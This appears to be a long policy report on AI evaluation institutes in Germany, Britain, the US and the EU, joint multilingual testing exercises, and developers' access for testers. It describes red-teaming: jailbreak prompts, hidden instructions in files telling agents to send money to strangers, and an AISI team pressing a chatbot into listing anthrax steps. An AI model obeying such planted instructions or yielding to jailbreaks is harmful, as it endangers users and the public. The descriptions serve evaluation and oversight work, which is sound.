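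China's nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which universities, laboratories and state-backed research institutes formed in 2025, mainly for exchanges with foreign institutes. Separately, a company must file a security assessment with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it offers a chatbot to the public. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July President Xi Jinping presented a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, through which China is to work with African, Latin American and Southeast Asian countries. If that organisation takes up testing, some small countries will have a choice of partners.

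### Germany's institute and the argument about its remit

Germany promised in Seoul in May 2024 to support AI safety institutes, then took more than two years to decide to set one up. The Mythos model seems to have sped up the decision. Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* reports that the German government did not initially receive access to the model, and Germans were debating whether attackers could use it against their banks. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry association, complained that the government did not understand in enough detail what frontier models could do and called for an institute modelled on Britain's.

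Germany's National Security Council approved the institute on 8 June 2026. The digital and interior ministries announced its opening in Berlin on 31 August, though a core team had been working since at least the start of that month. The institute draws on the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) for cyber security and the Federal Network Agency for safety more broadly, according to invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). Both agencies examine leading models, especially for cyber risks and increasingly for loss of control. The institute will expand in a second phase, possibly at another site.

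The main dispute is about what the larger institute should study. Bitkom wants it to concentrate on threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want it to also study ethical questions, privacy, whether people can oversee AI systems, and what happens when employers, hospitals, public offices and the police use them. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, sees these positions as two different ideas of an institute, a specialist laboratory and a public institution that examines how AI affects people across society.

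Industry associations argue that other authorities already competently handle labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics. They also say that an uncertain remit would make developers more reluctant to lend unreleased models, and Pralle and colleagues agree.

The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks, because an authority can be responsible for a problem without having anyone who can test for it. Suppose patients complain that the surgery's booking assistant has revealed their appointments to strangers. A data protection officer can apply the law, but someone still has to reproduce the leak. DFKI's researchers reasonably argue that a national institute could help with this.

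It could not test every booking assistant in Germany, however, and a team that tried would have little time left for frontier models. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* describes a concept from researchers at DFKI and several other institutions that partly avoids this problem. Kevin Baum, one of the researchers, wants a "roof with interfaces" to standards bodies, AI companies, researchers and authorities instead of another isolated centre. The institute could test frontier models itself and give the other authorities test tools and training. That seems a better start than a purely military-style remit or one that lists every social harm, mainly because few other German bodies can test frontier models.

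The German government's June decision seems to concern mainly cyber security, but in August the government promised a wider range of subjects later. It also gave the institute the job of assessing the opportunities of AI and passing security-relevant findings to companies and civil society. Assessing opportunities could become awkward. Britain took the search for public-sector uses of AI away from its testers in 2023, and Germany may end up giving its testers a version of that task.

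The AI Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models, but a specialised model trained on genomes might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Pralle and colleagues would have the institute test such models too, though they warn that a very wide definition of which models to test could spread it too thin.

The AI Office already evaluates general-purpose models and has exchanged information with the German institute. The German government says the two will complement each other. In principle they can, because national security remains a German responsibility, while the AI Office supervises developers across the EU. For example, the AI Office might ask whether a developer tested its model properly, while the German institute might ask whether the same model could break into the control systems of German waterworks, and what the operators should fix first.

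Both might run the same cyber benchmark on the same model in the same week. If their results differed, German ministers would have to decide which to believe, and the institute could not act against the developer. Wählisch therefore wants Germany to settle from the start which evaluations the institute will do, when it will support other agencies, and who must act on its findings. He also suggests that the institute advise German authorities on how to challenge assessments from companies and foreign institutes. This would take fewer resources than repeating all the tests, and the AI Office is unlikely to give Germany this advice.

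The institute's permanent legal form is still open; Pralle and colleagues favour a state-owned company, partly because it could pay more.

### Ten members and three joint exercises

The international network that governments proposed in Seoul began work in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but belong only through the EU. India and China are not members.

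Adan and colleagues count three published joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a November 2024 pilot of shared methods on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. The two exercises in 2025 were larger and provide more evidence about how models behave outside English.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the main part of the second exercise, which the network first announced in February 2025. Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models anyone can download, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards. A third model judged the answers, and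 then people fluent in each language did too.

The human judges found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, but all were within roughly 10 to 15 percentage points of it. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to these only about half the time. On privacy, answers were unexpectedly worse in English than in other languages.

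The automated judge was often wrong, and not only in languages with little training data. It disagreed with human judges on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 8.3 per cent in French. Its typical mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of another person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and recommended legal advice. The automated judge accepted the answer, but the human judge thought it helped the user get the hair tested.

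Translation caused subtler problems. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of *The Waste Land*, but T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there. A translator could have translated the prompt accurately without noticing this. Vij and colleagues recommend rewriting prompts for each culture, trying several automated judges, and running tests more than once, though their own main results came from a single run per language.

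The exercise also had a cyber part. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* gives its size as over 130,000 prompts and 40 tasks for agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks).

### Testing agents in nine languages

The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt only with agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the part on cyber security. The United States did not take part.

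For the first part, Singapore ran a large closed model and a smaller open one on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The languages were the same as in the previous exercise, except that Hindi was added and Cantonese and Malay were dropped. In some tasks the user was malicious and might ask for another person's chat history. In others the user was harmless, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, an innocent request contained a trap, such as a password in one of the tweets the user wanted posted. All the tools were simulated.

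The larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent, much lower rates than in the second exercise. An agent failed if it did something dangerous, but also if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, could not work the tools. About 30 per cent of harmless tasks in English ended in an execution failure. The rates therefore mix unsafe behaviour with incompetence, and a minister who saw only the averages could easily overestimate how often the agents acted dangerously.

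The Canadian team's work on Farsi shows that an agent can look safe because it is incompetent. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The team found many more failed tool calls in Farsi and concluded that the agents were simply worse at carrying out the instructions they had picked up. It expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

Automated judging was harder here too. One judge model disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili had the highest rates of disagreement. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the people. Seah and colleagues suggest agreeing on ambiguous tasks before the test, reporting each kind of task separately, and examining the steps an agent takes as well as the result.

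In the cyber part, AISI, the AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two sets of tasks in which an agent has to find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness, changing one setting at a time. The choice of task set affected success far more than the wording of the instructions or the removal of a single tool. Doubling the agents' limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) produced almost no extra successes. That result applies to those models, and in 2026 AISI found that higher computing limits did change the measured ability of agents.

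The testers' own mistakes caused some of the failures they measured. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which alone made four out of ten attempts fail. A stronger agent might have worked round these faults, but a tester who had not read the records would have attributed all the failures to the model.

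### Who did the work

Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the AI Office ran tests in the third. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them.

Kenya's role grew. In the second exercise, its staff judged and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, which are problems in Kenya that testers in London could easily overlook. Singapore then ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method.

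Adan and colleagues point out that the automated judges did worst in languages whose speakers had the least control over the tests. Kiswahili is one example, and the network tested Hindi and Telugu without any Indian member. They do not claim that this lack of control caused the errors, and they cannot tell whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. The official pass rates came from human judges, so Kenyan staff could correct the automated judges' errors in Kiswahili. But the staff could not easily repeat the whole test on a new model six months later, which is a more serious limitation for a national evaluation body.

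### A new name and some basic guidance

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their names.

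The original agreement was meant to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Members now speak mainly about better measurement and the confident adoption of AI, and CAISI (2026) says it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The daily work probably changed less than the name, since the joint exercises had been about test methods from the beginning. But Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025.

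The network has written guidance instead. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its first best practice document, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. It advises them to decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark. They should then check that the benchmark measures that, give the model a fair chance to show its ability, and compare the automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The last recommendation fits what happened with Japanese and Telugu.

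The guidance does not cover tests of safeguards or agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, uplift studies, or the interpretation of results. Much of the work of a body like AISI falls in these areas, so the guidance will help a new evaluator more than an established one. Members have agreed that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but UK AISI reported in February 2026 that there was no settled way to do this.

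UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists three shorter papers from members. Singapore wrote about testing systems under realistic conditions. Canada argued for openness about methods while withholding details that could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. France's paper for evaluators with few resources was perhaps the most practical. It recommends finding out what decision the test will inform, starting with a light test, and testing in more depth only if the light test finds something.

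### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

Britain and America completed a joint assessment much faster. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to make it available for download by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of its cyber abilities on 23 July. This gave governments a few days to read it before anyone could run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards.

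CAISI (2026) describes two main tests. The first used 41 recent weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest downloadable model for cyber tasks. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, the most serious result an attacker can achieve. The leading models did so in about 20 of the 41 cases.

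The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had also used on Mythos. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for two of the most capable models. Even one success is worrying for a small company with poor security, although the simulated network had no defenders and the attacker began with access to it.

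The comparison does not quite reflect ordinary use, because the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so an attacker might get more help from it than from a stronger American model whose filters work. The assessment was also narrow, because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run. Its overall cyber score is based on the browser benchmark alone.

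A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) soon quoted the finding about safeguards. In it, Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary how he would respond, and complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. A government in, say, Lithuania could have used the cyber results without running its own tests. But the assessment would not have helped if it was more worried about propaganda in Lithuanian, which Britain and America had not tested.

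### What a small country should do itself

A small country can rely on others for most findings about a model's general abilities. Kimi K3, for example, has the same ability to attack Chrome in Nairobi as in Washington. Most tests for chemical and biological dangers would also give the same results in both places, and they require secret knowledge and rare specialists. Repeating all these tests would use up a small budget to confirm what a larger institute had already published.

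It should do the work that depends on its own language, law and institutions. People in London are unlikely to know how mobile payment fraud begins in Kenya, or which software runs the health service in a country of two million people. It also needs a few engineers who can rerun another country's test on a model and notice a mistake like the misnamed file, because without them the government cannot judge foreign results.

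Such work doesn't have to be expensive. Adan and colleagues describe a speech recognition study by Sunbird AI, an organisation in Uganda, that took about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips. A South African team evaluated language models mostly on its own hardware with no outside funding, though it relied on volunteers to label the data. These jobs were much smaller than testing an agent's hacking skills, but they give a fair idea of what a modest language test costs.

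Access to unreleased models is harder to arrange. If Germany had to wait for Mythos, a smaller country can expect to wait longer, and will depend on what its partners are willing to share. In return, it can offer the native speakers and realistic local tasks that larger institutes need. Adan and colleagues propose that every member of a joint exercise should be able to run the models directly and should lead at least one part. The leaders could easily arrange this when the models are free to download, as both were in the second exercise. Kenya could start by running its own ten fraud tasks.

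## How evaluators get access to models

An evaluator who can only type questions into a finished product learns much less than one who can read a model's internal records or run the model on its own computers. Developers usually decide how much access to give. They have good reason to be careful, since if an unreleased model leaked, they could lose their lead over competitors and criminals could get a tool without filters.

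*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) compares what different kinds of access allow and what can go wrong with each. The paper, written for the British defence and security think tank RUSI with Google's support, draws on 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. It covers private firms and independent researchers who test closed models. It does not cover government testers, but the risk that someone steals a model using a tester's password probably applies to them too.

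The table gives their ratings for five kinds of access. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, and a dash means they gave no rating.

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Jailbreaks | Accidental leaks | Stolen logins | Access left open after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
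| Reading the internals, including the weights | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the internals, including retraining | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |

### From the public product to the weights

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator uses the product as any customer does. This can show what the public gets, for instance whether the surgery's booking assistant reveals other patients' appointments, but it can't explain a refusal. A chatbot that declines to help with a nerve agent may be unable to give instructions, or it may be able to but have a filter that blocks them. Hurel and colleagues also cite research by Stephen Casper and others, who objected that testers can try only a limited number of questions,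 that their expectations influence which ones they try, and that they may misread why the model answered as it did.

Even access limited to asking a model questions carries some risk. People find jailbreaks by asking repeatedly, and a competitor can train a copy of a model on its answers, a practice called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. But any paying customer can try the same things, so giving an evaluator this access adds little risk.

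At the next level of access, the developer switches off the filters or supplies a version trained less to refuse. The evaluator can then measure what the model could do for someone who gets past the safeguards. AISI and CAISI needed this access to the American models to compare them with Kimi K3. The RUSI ratings do not separate filtered from unfiltered questions, although the difference matters a great deal if somebody steals the login. A thief with this evaluator's password would get a version that helps with attacks, rather than the chatbot ordinary customers use. Google reported one such theft in August 2025, in which attackers stole access tokens from the chatbot supplier Salesloft and used them to copy large volumes of data belonging to customers of the software company Salesforce.

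Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can show an evaluator the raw version instead of a summary. The raw reasoning may mention that the task could be a test, or show that the model reached the right answer by a dubious shortcut. Evaluators can use logs of an agent's actions to tell whether the model or the test caused a failure, as with the misnamed file in the international network's exercise. A developer can also disclose the probabilities the model gave to the words it did not choose. Sharing these details makes distillation easier, because a copy can learn more from them than from answers alone.

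Retraining, or fine-tuning, means continuing a model's training on new examples. It lets an evaluator estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model after a few days' work, and check whether a low score understates what the model can do. For a model that its developer plans to offer for download, this is perhaps the most important test, because anyone will be able to retrain it. Hurel and colleagues consider the power to change a model the riskiest kind of access. Someone who has it could remove the safeguards or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave when a certain phrase appears. Working on a separate copy mostly protects customers from this, but the altered copy could still get out.

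The weights are the numbers that make up the trained network. An evaluator who can read them can study what happens inside the model as it answers, which may help to find backdoors or hidden knowledge. An evaluator who has a copy of them can also run the model on its own machines. Governments have a particular reason to want a copy, because some of their questions about weapons are secret and testers cannot type them into a company's server. A developer could protect the weights by letting testers inspect them only on its premises, but this would not protect the government's questions.

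The danger is that a copied file cannot be recalled. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

The last kind of access is to documents and staff. Training records can show whether the model had already seen a benchmark's answers. The developer's own test results let an evaluator check the company's claims, and an engineer can mention odd behaviour that was never written down. But training documents would also help a competitor build a similar model, and a list of failed safety tests would show attackers many of the model's weaknesses. The RUSI ratings do not cover conversations with staff. These leave fewer records to steal, but a company's lawyers may object to them most, because nobody can check in advance what an engineer will say.

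### How much weight the risk ratings can bear

The ratings are expert judgements about how an attack would work and do not estimate how often one happens. Most of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues describe involve competitors, suppliers or employees. The LLaMA leak comes closest to a case of outside testers losing a model, and Meta had not adequately restricted access to that model. The ratings are therefore useful for deciding which protections a test needs, but they do not prove that evaluators are dangerous.

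Some of the proposed protections place little burden on the evaluator, such as passwords that expire automatically and an agreed date for deleting data. Others suit private testers better than public ones. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluation sessions leave a record for review and that developers look for suspicious patterns in the questions. A government that accepted these measures when testing models for weapons risks would show the company which questions it considers dangerous and give it a good idea of how to pass the next test.

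Nobody has settled how much access is enough. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show how they meet the AI Act. Signatories promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including internal components and versions without safeguards where appropriate, but the code leaves both "sufficient" and "appropriate" open. A sensible reading would base access on what the evaluator is trying to find out. Testing a booking assistant for leaks requires little more than the product, while supporting a claim that a model could not help a skilled attacker requires at least a version without safeguards, and preferably one that the evaluator can retrain.

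### The American agreements

CAISI gets access to models through memoranda of understanding with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST announced that the institute would get access to major new models from both companies before and after release, and would work with the companies on research into risks.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026. CAISI's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda, a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). CAISI had renegotiated them to match the Commerce Secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI action plan.

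Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the new agreements let developers supply models with reduced or removed safeguards for national security tests. They also let CAISI test models before and after release, including in classified environments. Staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which coordinates government work on AI and national security. CAISI shares information with developers, who decide whether to improve their products. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

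This puts CAISI on at least the second rung, and testing in classified environments may put it higher. But outsiders know the agreements mainly from official announcements, so they cannot tell how many days CAISI gets, whether it ever sees raw reasoning or weights, or what would happen if a company sent a model the evening before launch. The testing framework under Executive Order 14409 is also secret. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that prominent organisations from both left and right had written to ask for the framework to be published.

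The agreements are voluntary, but an American company that refused would risk losing more than CAISI's goodwill. The day before the three companies signed, newspapers reported that the White House was considering requiring models to be cleared before release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that close ties with the security agencies can also bring lucrative contracts. AISI can't apply comparable pressure or offer comparable rewards, so CAISI's success with voluntary agreements is little evidence of how secure AISI's access is.

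### What the AI Office can demand

In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model has a legal duty to cooperate. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act set out the procedure, which would normally run like this:

1. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", an organised conversation in which the developer explains its internal tests and safeguards. This stage is optional.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and must mention the possible fines. The Act's panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to send one.
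3. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit.
4. The Commission then requests access to the model. Article 92 mentions programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
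5. The office can run the tests, or the Commission can appoint outside experts to do so, including members of the scientific panel. The experts must be independent of AI developers.
6. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these binding.

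A developer that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's main duties, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. The company has a right to respond before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

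The procedure gives the AI Office a way to obtain most levels of access. Article 92's references to source code and "further appropriate technical means" probably cover a version of the model without safeguards, and perhaps the weights, but the article names neither and a developer could argue about both. Requesting documents, reading them, consulting the board and then requesting access could easily take the office longer than the time between two of a developer's releases.

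Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the AI Office has used these powers since it gained them in August 2026. The Act does not require the Commission to announce a request, and the early stages may be private conversations. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. This reluctance supports the German industry groups' argument for separating testing from enforcement, but it also explains why the Act does not let developers decide whether to grant access.

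### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in fields such as cyber security and the life sciences. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards.

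The following week, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI before the launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* described this as a first for a major model. AISI's lack of access is well established. Anthropic's announcement limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations", and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that AISI did not have access, as *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported.

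It is less certain that this was the first time AISI had missed a model. A committee of MPs found in 2024 that AISI could not get some developers' models before release. Outsiders cannot check, because ministers do not say which models AISI receives. When a member of Parliament asked in January about OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* made the narrower and safer claim that AISI had never before missed an Anthropic model.

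British officials suspected that American AI companies were turning protectionist. Semafor reported a related fear in Britain that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models. Anthropic did not explain its decision, but said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising the company. It told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the week before.

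On 24 September Politico reported a more likely explanation. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

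This request may have kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but that is still an inference. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request, and Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI did give GPT-6 Astra to AISI before release, which doesn't fit well with the American official's account unless the US government had already finished its own tests. The official's reason is more convincing for a model that finds security holes than for frontier models in general, because a few days' head start could let American hospitals or banks repair their software. However, AISI wanted the model for testing and had no plans to distribute it.

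The White House reversed its position within three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the Telegraph's report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, announced the next day that AISI would keep its early access. He was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but warned that nobody who relies on "someone else's technology" should count on any outcome being permanent (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

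Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, again as the less restricted version of a Fable model, and invited organisations in cyber security and biomedical research to apply for access (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This time AISI had the model before release. The system card, the report Anthropic publishes when it launches a model, has a separate section on AISI's tests. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card two days later in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

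### Is voluntary access enough?

Voluntary access has usually worked. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that AISI assessed between 2023 and 2025. AISI lost early access to Anthropic's best models for only one release of Mythos. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute judged in September that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". That looks too pessimistic after Mythos 5.2, though the two years have not passed.

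In September, AISI had neither the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards nor time to report problems before the launch. These two things matter most for measuring how much help an attacker could get from the model. AISI could still have queried the model from launch day, like any other customer.

The weakness of the voluntary route is that AISI can test a model only if the developer is willing to share it and the US government lets the developer do so. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and artists' rights, was considering only the developer when he wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". He wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory.

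If Parliament made access before release a condition of selling in Britain, a developer such as Anthropic could not choose to leave AISI out of a British launch. The law might also help a company resist a White House request not to share a model, because the company could reply that British law required it to give access. It would not help much against an order, because the export controls of June 2026 showed that Washington can forbid an American company to share a model with foreigners. A company facing conflicting laws would probably obey the American one and delay its British launch.

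Such a law might not have covered Mythos 5.1 if it applied only to models on sale in Britain, because Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The EU's AI Act regulates the model itself, whatever the product is called. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in Europe, the AI Office could reasonably argue that its powers cover the model behind both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, though this argument works only after release.

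Europe has so far negotiated for access to models. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, and it still had no access to Mythos 5.1. *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the agency's access to Mythos 5. ENISA cannot use the powers in Articles 91 to 93, which belong to the Commission and the AI Office, so its long wait does not prove that those powers fail. Even so, Europe's market of 450 million people did not get it priority access.

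American control may extend to ordinary customers too. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, CNBC reported in July that the US government had to approve the lists of partners who receive the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed. If they were right, a developer may not always be free to give a foreign tester access, even when the two have a good relationship.

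Britain can offer extra testing in return. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If AISI finds a flaw in an American model before launch, American users also benefit, and the developer gets the testing free. This may have helped change minds in Washington, though the reports of the reversal include no American explanation.

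A duty on developers would therefore be worth having, mainly in case a company stops cooperating. Britain also needs a commitment from the US government, preferably with a deadline, to protect AISI against another request like September's. If the US promised that AISI would receive each model within, say, a week of CAISI, the Americans could still look first, but ministers would have a date after which they could complain, which they did not have when Mythos 5.1 came out.

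## Staff, pay and the use of outside testers

A government gains little from early access to a model if it has nobody able to test it. Few people can do this work, and AI companies pay them far more than most governments do. Evaluation bodies have responded by raising pay and borrowing staff, and several American states now want private organisations to do some of the testing.

### Who does what in an evaluation

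The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes four AISI experts trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but after the team used a program to send it thousands of questions and prompts, it eventually listed materials and gave step-by-step instructions.

Machine learning engineers write programs like that one and handle elicitation. They usually can't tell whether a recipe would work, so a biologist or chemist has to read the answer and look for the step where a real attempt would fail. A cyber specialist does the same for attack code. Statisticians decide how many attempts the team needs and whether the difference between two models could be due to chance. To measure how a model affects people, social scientists recruit volunteers and run a trial, as in AISI's study of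 whether chatbots can change political opinions.

Security staff protect the passwords to unreleased models and the logs, which by this point contain instructions for making anthrax. Officials then turn the results into advice, such as whether hospitals need to change anything this month.

Much of an evaluator's work is reading. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, found the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. A body with powerful computers but few staff could easily produce scores that nobody there understands.

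The institute also expects a new body to need most of its engineers early on, because a finished test can run for many years before it needs a major update. That looks optimistic, and a body will probably always need people who build tests. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, put the average gap between leading developers' releases at about two months and warn that test methods can go out of date even when a system stays the same.

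Testing a system in everyday use also takes people who know the setting. Kalkar and colleagues want teams to include interviewers and, where relevant, members of the affected community, such as people with disabilities. A receptionist at the doctor's surgery might quickly notice that the booking assistant is offering appointments during the nurse's lunch break.

### Budgets and headcounts

| Body | Date of figures | Money | Staff |
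|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | October 2025 to mid-2026 | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year planned until 2029/30 | More than 100 technical staff |
| US: CAISI | 2026 | $10 million a year from Congress, plus part of a $10 million loan | Small specialist teams |
| Canada | 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Government office, with academics on grants |
| Singapore | 2022 | S$50 million for the host research centre | University researchers |
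| Germany | August 2026 | Undecided; most proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year | Core team from two agencies |

The table leaves out the AI Office, whose testers form one unit of a larger regulator.

Counts of staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) differ. Its website gave more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026, while The Star reported roughly 100 employees altogether. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, a position paper by Bitkom, gives more than 250. The website's figure excludes policy, operations and strategy staff, so the total must be higher than 100. The Institute for Progress assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, a ratio it considers typical of AISI. At that ratio, support workers alone would not bring the total anywhere near 250.

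AISI's budget may be about to shrink. The British science ministry's research spending plans (DSIT, 2025) cut it from £66 million a year to £60 million and hold it there for four years, although the money was supposed to maintain current operations. AISI's website still gave £66 million in mid-2026, and the Cabinet Office may have changed the plan since taking over the institute. If it hasn't, AISI will be able to afford fewer people each year as pay rises. Pralle and colleagues cite a payroll company's finding that pay for AI safety specialists has risen by 45 per cent since 2023.

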